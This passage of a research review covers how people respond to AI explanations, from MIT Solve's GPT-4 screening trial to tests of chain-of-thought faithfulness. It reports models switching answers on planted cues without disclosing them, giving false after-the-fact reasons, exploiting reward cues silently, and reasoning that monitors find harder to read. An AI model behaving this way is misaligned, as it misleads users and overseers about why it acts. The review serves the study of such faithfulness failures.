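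GPT-4 produced its judgments and reasons beforehand, and the researchers hid the reasons from some screeners, so the recommendations were the same in both AI conditions. This avoids a problem in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, where asking GPT-4 for a step-by-step explanation also changed its diagnoses. Lane and colleagues describe the reasons as plausible narratives, not faithful accounts, because they come from the same text generation as the recommendation. They say that even the step-by-step reasoning behind them does not record how GPT-4 decided.

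The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners who worked alone never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often they happened to agree with it. Some figures are calculated from the effects that the draft reports.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | Recommendation only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
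| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone raised screeners' agreement from 54 to 73 per cent, and the written reasons added only two points. Most of the increase in this trial therefore did not depend on explanations.

Reasons did matter when GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion. Screeners who read its reasons agreed about 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Screeners working alone disagreed with these recommendations more often than with any others, passing 76 per cent of the applications concerned. In interviews, Lane and colleagues learned that people tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt if they have no clear reason to reject it,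 and GPT-4's text gave them a reason.

A screener who reads that a product has no prototype can look for one in the application. To check a claim that an application is not good enough to be worth a reviewer's time, she has to read the whole application and form her own view, which takes longer than accepting the claim.

The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application. The reasons ran to about 200 words, which take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, a third of the time available. Screeners took no longer with the reasons than without them, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's text left less time for the application.

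Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, and the records partly fit this account. When GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion without giving reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject it, perhaps because they were searching the application for the fault. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an application on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to justify passing the application. The clicks therefore do not show that closer reading caused anyone to overrule GPT-4.

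Expertise made little difference to the overall effect of GPT-4's advice, which was similar for MIT Solve's own people and for the students, with or without reasons. This fits poorly with the suggestion by Xu and colleagues that medical knowledge protected physicians from bad advice, although the two tasks are very different. Physicians have learned what a lymphoma looks like, but someone who has screened applications for years may have strong preferences and no way of finding out whether those preferences were right.

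The trial was less like real work than its setting suggests. It used real applications and included 20 employees, but about half of the participants were undergraduates. An average of 63 people screened each application, whereas MIT Solve normally assigns two, so probably few of them felt that a start-up's future depended on their answer.

### How the reading changed

The 2024 draft mainly emphasised that people followed advice more when it came with reasons. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarised the draft for managers and described written reasons as particularly effective, because they gave the recommendations credibility and context. It also warned about uncritical acceptance. But "effective" here referred to compliance, and a supplementary analysis in the draft found that screeners who saw only the recommendations picked better applications,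 as rated by outside reviewers, than those who worked alone or those who also read the reasons.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that people screened better with AI recommendations than alone, but that adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement. The paradox in the title is that explanations meant to help people supervise the AI make them defer to it. Screeners were more likely to agree with the AI when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. Consistent objections may make a proposal look worse than mixed comments would, but GPT-4's comments on an application could be consistent and all mistaken.

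A 2026 version of the study was less favourable to written reasons. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of how AI affects new product development. Screeners given GPT-4's recommendations without reasons made better decisions than those working alone, but screeners who also received reasons did not. Reasons made screeners follow recommendations to reject more than recommendations to accept, but did not help them tell GPT-4's correct judgments from its mistakes. Screeners given reasons also paid less attention to the applications and overruled GPT-4 less, even when doing so would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest in borderline cases.

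The 2025 and 2026 versions therefore differ on whether screeners given reasons did better than screeners without any AI. They may have measured quality differently. The 2024 draft used outside judges' ratings, while Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the 2026 version, describes the benchmark as the verdicts of four human experts. In all three versions, screeners given reasons did no better than those given only the recommendation.

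Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that written reasons substantially increased wrongful rejections, meaning rejections of applications that the expert panel would have advanced. Wright describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but the students among them were not. The figures from the 2024 draft give a rough idea of how the increase could happen. They can be applied to good applications that GPT-4 has failed on a subjective criterion, if screeners follow these recommendations as often as they follow the rest. Out of every 100 such decisions, screeners would wrongly reject 44 when they see only the recommendation and 56 when they also read the reasons. They would also correctly reject 12 more in every 100 decisions about poor applications that GPT-4 has failed in the same way.

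Whether a wrongful rejection or a wrongful acceptance matters more depends on the organisation. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that explanations that make people readier to reject could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm. A competition that looks for unusual ideas has more to lose from a wrongful rejection, and it will seldom learn of one, because an application rejected at the first stage never reaches a judge who might have liked it.

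De Freitas and colleagues also raise the concern that an AI system that learns from a panel's decisions will learn the panel's shared idea of what looks promising, which develops over years of working together and often isn't put into words. A new colleague might question that idea, but when the system presents it as a reasoned judgment on each application, people are less likely to notice that it is only the panel's old preference. This concern applies in a mild form to MIT Solve's trial, because the researchers gave GPT-4 examples of applications that staff had passed and failed the year before.

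De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the simplest option in screening is to withhold the reasons. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which covers one model, one kind of text and a time limit of two and a half minutes. The researchers also propose giving arguments for both accepting and rejecting an application, an approach that looked promising in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues. Several of MIT Solve's screeners wanted to form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's, as Xu and colleagues recommend for clinicians.

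### What MIT Solve took into use

The trial measured whether screeners followed advice the researchers gave them, but there is also evidence about adoption. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the organisation went on to use an AI tool, developed with the same universities, in its yearly competitions. The tool estimated how likely each application was to pass and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff had to decide only the "To Review" applications.

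Staff later audited 80 of the applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which MIT Solve considers the safer mistake. The tool had failed the other two, which human screeners would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of these and that the other would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

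The tool's reasons did much less well than its decisions. In 53 per cent of the applications that both the tool and staff had failed, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. The tool's reasons were most often wrong about how well the idea fitted the competition or how it used technology. Staff thought better of the longer written comments, and judged 63 per cent of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve decided it was not yet ready to send them.

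The organisation therefore trusted the tool to reject applicants but not to tell them why. It had tested the tool's decisions at length before using them, and those tests seem to have persuaded it more than any explanation could. An applicant given a wrong reason would be in the same position as the woman refused a loan for "insufficient income", and might spend a year improving the wrong part of her project.

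MIT Solve was already using the tool when it carried out this audit, and after finding many of the tool's reasons wrong, it was still considering letting the tool reject more applications without human review. This was one small organisation's choice, so it cannot show how often others would do the same. Staff could also read the tool's reasons, so MIT Solve had not adopted a system that gave none.

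The audit is also relevant to the earlier trial, although the tool had changed since then. Staff call several criteria objective, including whether a product uses technology, and a reader with enough time can check a statement about this against the application. Staff who did so found many errors.

### Better advice to job seekers

Improving the advice itself can also make it more acceptable. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) report two randomised trials with France Travail, the French public employment service, in which different algorithms chose the vacancies that job seekers saw. One existing algorithm selected jobs that matched people's stated preferences. Another, trained on past hires, selected jobs they were likely to get.

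For the second trial, Bied and colleagues designed algorithms that also took account of which jobs people tended to apply for. These led to considerably more clicks and applications than the original algorithms. The comparisons were between algorithms, so the gains came from better recommendations and cannot be credited to explanations. A recommendation can still inform people without giving a reason. Bied and colleagues point out that job seekers may be mistaken about what jobs exist, and that a list of suitable vacancies can correct them.

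Their analysis also shows why an organisation should not judge advice by how many people follow it. Under their assumptions, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to p × −ln(1 − a), where a is the chance that she applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds. If she has a 20 per cent chance of applying for each of two vacancies, −ln(1 − a) is about 0.22 for both. If an application would have a 50 per cent chance of success for one and 5 per cent for the other, their values are about 0.11 and 0.011. The two recommendations are equally likely to lead to an application, but the first is worth ten times as much to her.

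A study of acceptance would count an explanation as a success if it persuaded a job seeker to apply for a job, even if she would probably be rejected and might have used the time to apply for one where she had a better chance. In France, Bied and colleagues found that an algorithm that targeted applications served job seekers nearly as well as one designed to approximate their real benefit, but they could learn this only by estimating the benefit separately.

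### Reasons that staff could check

*Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Julian Senoner and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which explanations led professionals to make better decisions. Workers from an electronics factory checked images of products for defects, making 9,600 assessments, and radiologists checked chest X-rays for lung lesions, making 5,650. All of them had help from an AI system. Some saw only its assessment, and others also saw a heatmap of the areas in the image that had led to it.

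Heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (plausible range 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3). Both ranges are wide, but neither result is likely to be due to chance. The participants did the kind of work they did every day, but in experiments rather than on a production line or in a clinic, so the results do not show whether the gains would last or whether either workplace would have adopted the system.

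A heatmap shows a worker which part of the product to inspect. If she finds a crack there, she can accept the AI's verdict, and if the part is sound, she has good reason to overrule it. She does not need to know how the system works or work out what it may have left out. Fok and Weld argue that explanations can improve decisions when they let a person check the answer, as the heatmap does here.

Their argument explains much of what happened in the other organisations. Staff at the fashion company could read the model, but they could not compare it with next month's sales, which had not happened yet. A counsellor at the employment service could read that age had raised a candidate's risk, but had no way to see whether the candidate would find work. At MIT Solve, written reasons increased agreement on the subjective criteria, which no passage in the application could settle, but made no clear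 difference on the objective ones.

However, the heatmaps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not reliably protect hospital clinicians from biased models. This may be because those clinicians had to decide what was causing a patient's respiratory failure. A trained person can see a lesion or a broken component at the spot the heatmap marks, but has to infer the cause of an illness from the X-ray and the patient's history together.

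These studies also cannot separate the effect of making an explanation easy to check from the effect of using pictures. Every explanation that helped was an image, and the unhelpful ones were a readable model, scores or text, except for the heatmaps of Jabbour and colleagues. A written explanation can be just as easy to check, for instance "the second pin from the left is bent". A fair test would give some factory workers that sentence, others a heatmap, and a third group a general statement such as "the product does not meet the quality standard". If the first two groups did equally well and the third did worse, giving people a specific place to look would matter more than whether the explanation was text or an image.

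A factory worker who doubts a heatmap can look at the product, but people tend to check a chatbot's text by asking the chatbot. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. They had no comparable object to inspect, and their attempts to verify an answer produced more arguments for it. The more they challenged the model, the more forceful its responses became, even when it was wrong.

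## Tests that plant a hidden influence in the question

The trials and experiments so far measured how people responded to explanations, but not whether the explanations gave the real cause of the advice. MIT Solve's staff could tell when their tool's reasons were wrong about an application, but not whether those reasons had led the tool to reject it. Researchers can test this by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer. They then know a cause of the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. The results are evidence about faithfulness and do not measure any kind of acceptance.

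Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### How the test works

The most common version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
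2. Ask the question again with a cue that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

If the model first answers C, then switches to B and defends B without mentioning the professor, its explanation leaves out what probably changed the answer. The disclosure rate is the share of switches to the cued option in which the explanation mentions the cue.

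Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a question has k options. The first answer and the cued answer take up two of them, which leaves k − 2 options that the cue does not favour. If chance switches spread evenly, the average number of switches to each of these options shows roughly how many switches to the cued option were also due to chance. The corrected rate is:

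disclosure rate = M ÷ (S − E ÷ (k − 2))

S is the number of answers that switched to the cued option, E is the number that switched to any other option, and M is the number of explanations, out of S, that mention the cue. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with four options each. With the cue, 100 answers switch to the cued option and 40 switch to the two remaining options. About 40 ÷ 2 = 20 of the 100 switches were therefore due to chance, and the cue caused about 80. If 24 of the 100 explanations mention the cue, the disclosure rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30 per cent. Without the correction for chance, it would be 24 per cent.

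This correction does not work for a yes-or-no decision such as the bank's, because k − 2 is then zero. A tester would instead have to submit the same application many times without the cue to see how often the recommendation changes by itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* that the correction also fails when the cue points to the right answer. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the cue, so chance switches cluster on the cued option. When Redwood removed every question that the model could sometimes answer correctly without the cue, it lost about 41 per cent of these data.

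### Professors, answer keys and earlier answers

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before companies released reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues Turpin's team used included an answer suggested by a supposed expert and a pattern in the position of the right answers. These cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

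Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of cue in questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young reports that when the cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

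Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds of cue together changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces disclosed the cue in 69.7 per cent of them. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The sixth kind, which always placed the cued option first, changed too few answers to give a useful rate.

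| Cue | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two cues with the lowest rates are the most likely to occur in ordinary use. People often tell a chatbot what they or an expert think, and most conversations include the model's earlier answers, but users rarely paste in a stolen answer key.

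The rates above come from reasoning traces. Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the cue, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. A keyword search is crude, and the answers may contain fewer of these words partly because they are shorter than the traces. But many people read only the final answer, so they may never learn of an influence that the trace discloses.

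### How the judge changes the rate

Researchers usually ask another language model whether a trace discloses the cue, and the result depends heavily on which judge they use and what they ask it. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the trace relied on the cue to reach its answer. A second method counted any trace containing certain phrases as disclosing the cue and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor cue, the second method gave a disclosure rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for the first.

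Most of these traces therefore mentioned the professor, but many did so without showing that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. Such a mention at least alerts readers to the opinion, but it can also mislead them. If the trace argues for B at length and then adds that the professor agrees, the argument will seem to have decided the answer.

Chen and colleagues reported a disclosure rate of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young's two methods gave 74.8 and 94.8 per cent. Young worded the cues more explicitly and may have tested an updated version of the model. Redwood Research could not reproduce the 39 per cent figure with a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but came close to it with the older Claude 3 Opus. There are no reliable labels for the traces, so nobody can tell which judge is right. A difference of 20 or 30 points between two studies may therefore not reflect any difference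 between the models.

### Influences in a user's own documents

A chatbot that can open someone's email or notes may pick up her opinions without being told them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how often the reasoning traces of 15 open-weight models mention this influence. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learned the user's political leaning either from her message or from a file that a tool had opened. The text either summarised her views or was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

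Gema and colleagues counted a trace as disclosure only if it contained a stated intention to fit the answer to the user's views, not just a mention of those views. All 15 models disclosed less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's views than when they read a summary of them.

They also measured how often a model followed the user's views without disclosing it, as a share of all the cases with a cue. If 50 out of 100 answers follow the user's views and 30 of their traces disclose it, this share is 20 per cent. This matters because a low disclosure rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue. Some OLMo models had low disclosure rates in the tool conditions but also followed few of the cues. GPT-OSS models often followed the user's views and seldom disclosed it, although GPT-OSS-120B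 had the second-highest disclosure rate in Young's study. Evidently, a model that often discloses one kind of influence may seldom disclose another.

Asking models to disclose their sources did not reliably make them do so. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute all relevant information to its source, the gap in disclosure between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed at least partly because disclosure got worse for information in the user's message.

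### Contradictory reasons without a planted cue

All these tests use artificial cues, and explanations might be more faithful without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025) therefore looked for models that contradicted themselves on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?"

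Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered correctly that the Ajay River, in India, is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the published example, its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no, incorrectly, in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts instead, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

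Arcuschin and colleagues had 15 models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy differed greatly between the two versions and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs.

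These percentages cannot be compared with disclosure rates, because they are calculated from all the pairs, while disclosure rates count only cases in which a known influence changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself, yet it disclosed only a quarter of the cues that changed its answers in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Contradictions are also weaker evidence of what caused an answer, because the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls. Its explanations would then accurately reflect reasoning from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model leans toward an answer and justifies it afterwards, partly because they detected some of the leaning in measurements inside the models before the reasoning began.

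### Whether newer models disclose more

For a time, Anthropic had no current figure from this kind of test. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) said that recent Claude models no longer followed planted cues often enough for the test to work. One card said, "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

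Redwood repeated the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed cues to wrong answers. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones Chen and colleagues had tested, but far more than "essentially not at all", the phrase Anthropic used in its card for Claude Opus 4. An automated system ran Redwood's experiments, and the person in charge was about 85 per cent confident in the basic conclusions.

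Disclosure had not risen in every model. Open-weight reasoning models disclosed cues most often. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 disclosed them fairly well, but the later GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong cue and rarely disclosed it. *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable*, another replication, reports a similar contrast. With simple cues, the rate at which GPT-5.5 gave the cued answer without disclosing the cue was 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which it gave that answer with no cue. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was three points.

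OpenAI's and Google's models and the newest Claude models show only a summary of their reasoning, so Redwood's judge could not check whether the original trace had mentioned the cue. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the traces have become less faithful, though they better reflect what users learn, since users also see the summary.

Redwood also found that every model disclosed wrong cues more often than right ones. The gap was typically 34 points, or 19 after removing questions the model could answer unaided. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with an even larger gap, in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6 per cent of harmful cues and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A user who gets a right answer that came from an undisclosed cue will think the model solved the problem, and may rely on it next time, when there is no cue.

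The newest system cards report on monitorability, which is how well someone can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. This is broader than disclosure of planted cues. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from its earlier models to GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than monitoring earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These companies mostly used private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat or compare, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate a decline of this kind.

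### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test treats every incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on far more calculations than a few paragraphs can describe. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* makes the related argument that the work by Turpin and colleagues refutes only the naive view that the question affects the answer solely through the written reasoning.

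Zaman and Srivastava ran the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80 per cent of the explanations omitted the cue. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many comparisons, and in 60 per cent in one. They also used a second method, which makes the model unlearn one step of the reasoning at a time. For one of the models, they found a step that affected the answer in at least half of the cases the method could assess.

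A cue can also affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for B, and that argument may then lead it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the cue's effect occurs this way. In such cases, the model might have answered differently without the argument.

That defence is of little help to the woman the bank refused. Her postcode might lead the model to write about her modest salary, and those sentences might then contribute to the refusal. "Insufficient income" would be one of the real causes, but she would still not learn from it what would change the decision.

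Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question to separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. They argue that if a model leaves things out only to be brief, some of its explanations should mention the cue. With the professor cue, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it nearly 90 per cent of the time for one model, but less than half the time for the other two. When the cue was hidden in data or marked by black squares, generating more explanations hardly increased the chance of a mention.

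The 90 per cent figure shows that the model can produce a fuller explanation, but a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would mention him about 89 per cent of the time.

A model that has merely left a reason out of its explanation should give that reason when asked directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some of the inserted sentences gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others gave an offensive one, hatred of humans. The lists included the obvious choice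 more than 99 per cent of the time without the insertion and between 7 and 44 per cent of the time with it, which is good evidence that traces can affect answers. Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the name was missing. The table shows how often they gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Plausible reason disclosed | Offensive reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
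| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In most other cases the models gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields, so their explanations were false, not just incomplete. The experiment is artificial because the researchers wrote the reason themselves, and they counted a disclosure only if the model presented the reason as its own. The follow-up questions also seem to have covered some lists that included the expected name, which would make the rate for DeepSeek-R1 too low. Even so, Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason four times as often as the offensive one, so its explanations depended partly on how acceptable the reason was.

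### Easy clues and hard ones

A model can follow "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning, so its trace need not mention the cue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes the usual test misleading. Its researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. They used open questions instead of multiple choice, so that a model was unlikely to guess correctly, and made some of the clues hard to work out. One clue was an email that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta.

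Among 21,272 responses to clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly reports that models acknowledged a leaked answer in 1 to 3 per cent of cases, but that the rate for a clue in the form of an equation was often above 80 per cent.

METR's near-perfect result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness, which counts a trace as faithful if it contains the calculation in the clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace in which the model claims to have seen the sum in a dream and then works it out correctly still counts. Under a stricter definition, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. A reader could usually follow the calculation but could not always tell that it came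 from a clue. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

The bank's decision is an easy problem in this sense. A model can associate a postcode with refusal without writing anything down, so METR's finding gives the applicant no assurance. The range of such problems is also growing. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Disclosure is not guaranteed on hard problems either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but that reasoning did not reveal the property the researchers were looking for.

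### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes outputs like the best-rated ones more likely. If only the final answer earns points, an attempt that follows a cue scores the same whether it mentions the cue or gives an unrelated argument.

Young reports that in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, this kind of training made the traces modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit cues for reward, their traces mentioned the cues less than 2 per cent of the time.

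Rewarding text that readers like can weaken the connection further. If raters dislike "refused because of the postcode" and approve of "insufficient income", training makes the second explanation more likely. The model could earn the better rating by giving the postcode less weight or by changing only the explanation. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace can remove the content without changing the behaviour. In line with this warning, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) states that the company continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Developers do train the final answers to please readers, which may be one reason Young found cues in so many more traces than answers.

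Such training cannot be the only cause. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictory justifications in 3.25 per cent of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, which had no training to follow instructions or please users, and in 2.09 per cent for the later Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had such training. Young found no strong relationship between disclosure and model size. Disclosure rates differed widely even between models of the same size, at 81.0 per cent for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and 56.3 per cent for QwQ-32B, but their training differed in too many ways to show which part mattered. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes a related problem to alignment training, which is meant to make models safe and helpful. When GPT-4o departed from its instructions on how to handle a source document, its reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure.

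Developers could instead reward models for mentioning planted cues. Zaman and Srivastava warn that this would encourage models to pass the test without making their explanations reflect what drives their decisions. A model trained this way might mention every planted cue and still write "insufficient income" when the cause was a postcode that no tester had planted.

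## Tests of whether an explanation predicts or matches what the model does

A planted-cue test checks for one omission that researchers set up in advance, so an explanation that fails it may still tell a reader a lot about the model. Other tests check whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, or whether its stated reasons match the factors that changed the answer. Self-explanations do better on some of these tests than on planted-cue tests. These results are also evidence about faithfulness rather than acceptance, though a loan officer who can predict a model's answers is better placed to decide when to follow them.

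### Predicting the next answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who reads this will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has given the reader a false idea of how it handles such questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to introduce a test of simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. (Yanda Chen later led the planted-cue tests at Anthropic.)

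In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers excluded questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the explaining model answered as its explanation implied.

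GPT-4, for instance, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues consider this low, since random guessing would get half of the answers right. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision was also almost uncorrelated with annotators' ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.012), although the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. A developer who trains a model to write explanations that people approve of therefore cannot assume that those explanations will also help people predict what the model does.

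Precision does not measure how much the explanation helped someone predict the model's answers. Someone who knows only that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers by working out the right answers herself.

### With and without the explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing comparison between predictions of a model's answers made with and without its explanation. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on short profiles from seven datasets. A model might read about a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, predict whether he has heart disease, and explain its prediction. The researchers then found another profile in the same dataset that differed in no more than two details. A second model saw both profiles and the first model's answer to the original one, and predicted the first model's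 answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it.

Suppose the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. The gain is nine points out of a possible 30. The normalised gain expresses this as a fraction:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without) = (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

A rise from 90 to 93 per cent would also give 0.30, because it removes three tenths of the errors. A value of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

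Explanations from all 18 models made the predictors more accurate. The normalised gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. These figures average the results of five predictors over 7,000 pairs of profiles. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, a normalised gain of 34.7 per cent, but nearly one prediction in five was still wrong.

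The researchers also tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the best models in each family, self-explanations produced normalised gains of 30 to 36 per cent, and the replacements produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. The researchers take this difference as evidence of self-knowledge, but the replacements still produced about nine tenths of the gain. Models learn from much the same writing, and most presumably associate the same symptoms with heart disease, so an explanation can help to predict a model's answers merely by stating a rule that many models share.

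Explanations may also help partly by making the predictors less likely to predict that the answer will change, which they did too often without an explanation. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35 per cent of the time without the explanation and 18 per cent with it. The two strongest predictors made the fewest mistakes of this kind and gained about five points from explanations, whereas the other three gained 11 or 12. A comparison with an empty explanation, such as "the profile fits the diagnosis", would show whether any text that supports the first answer has this effect.

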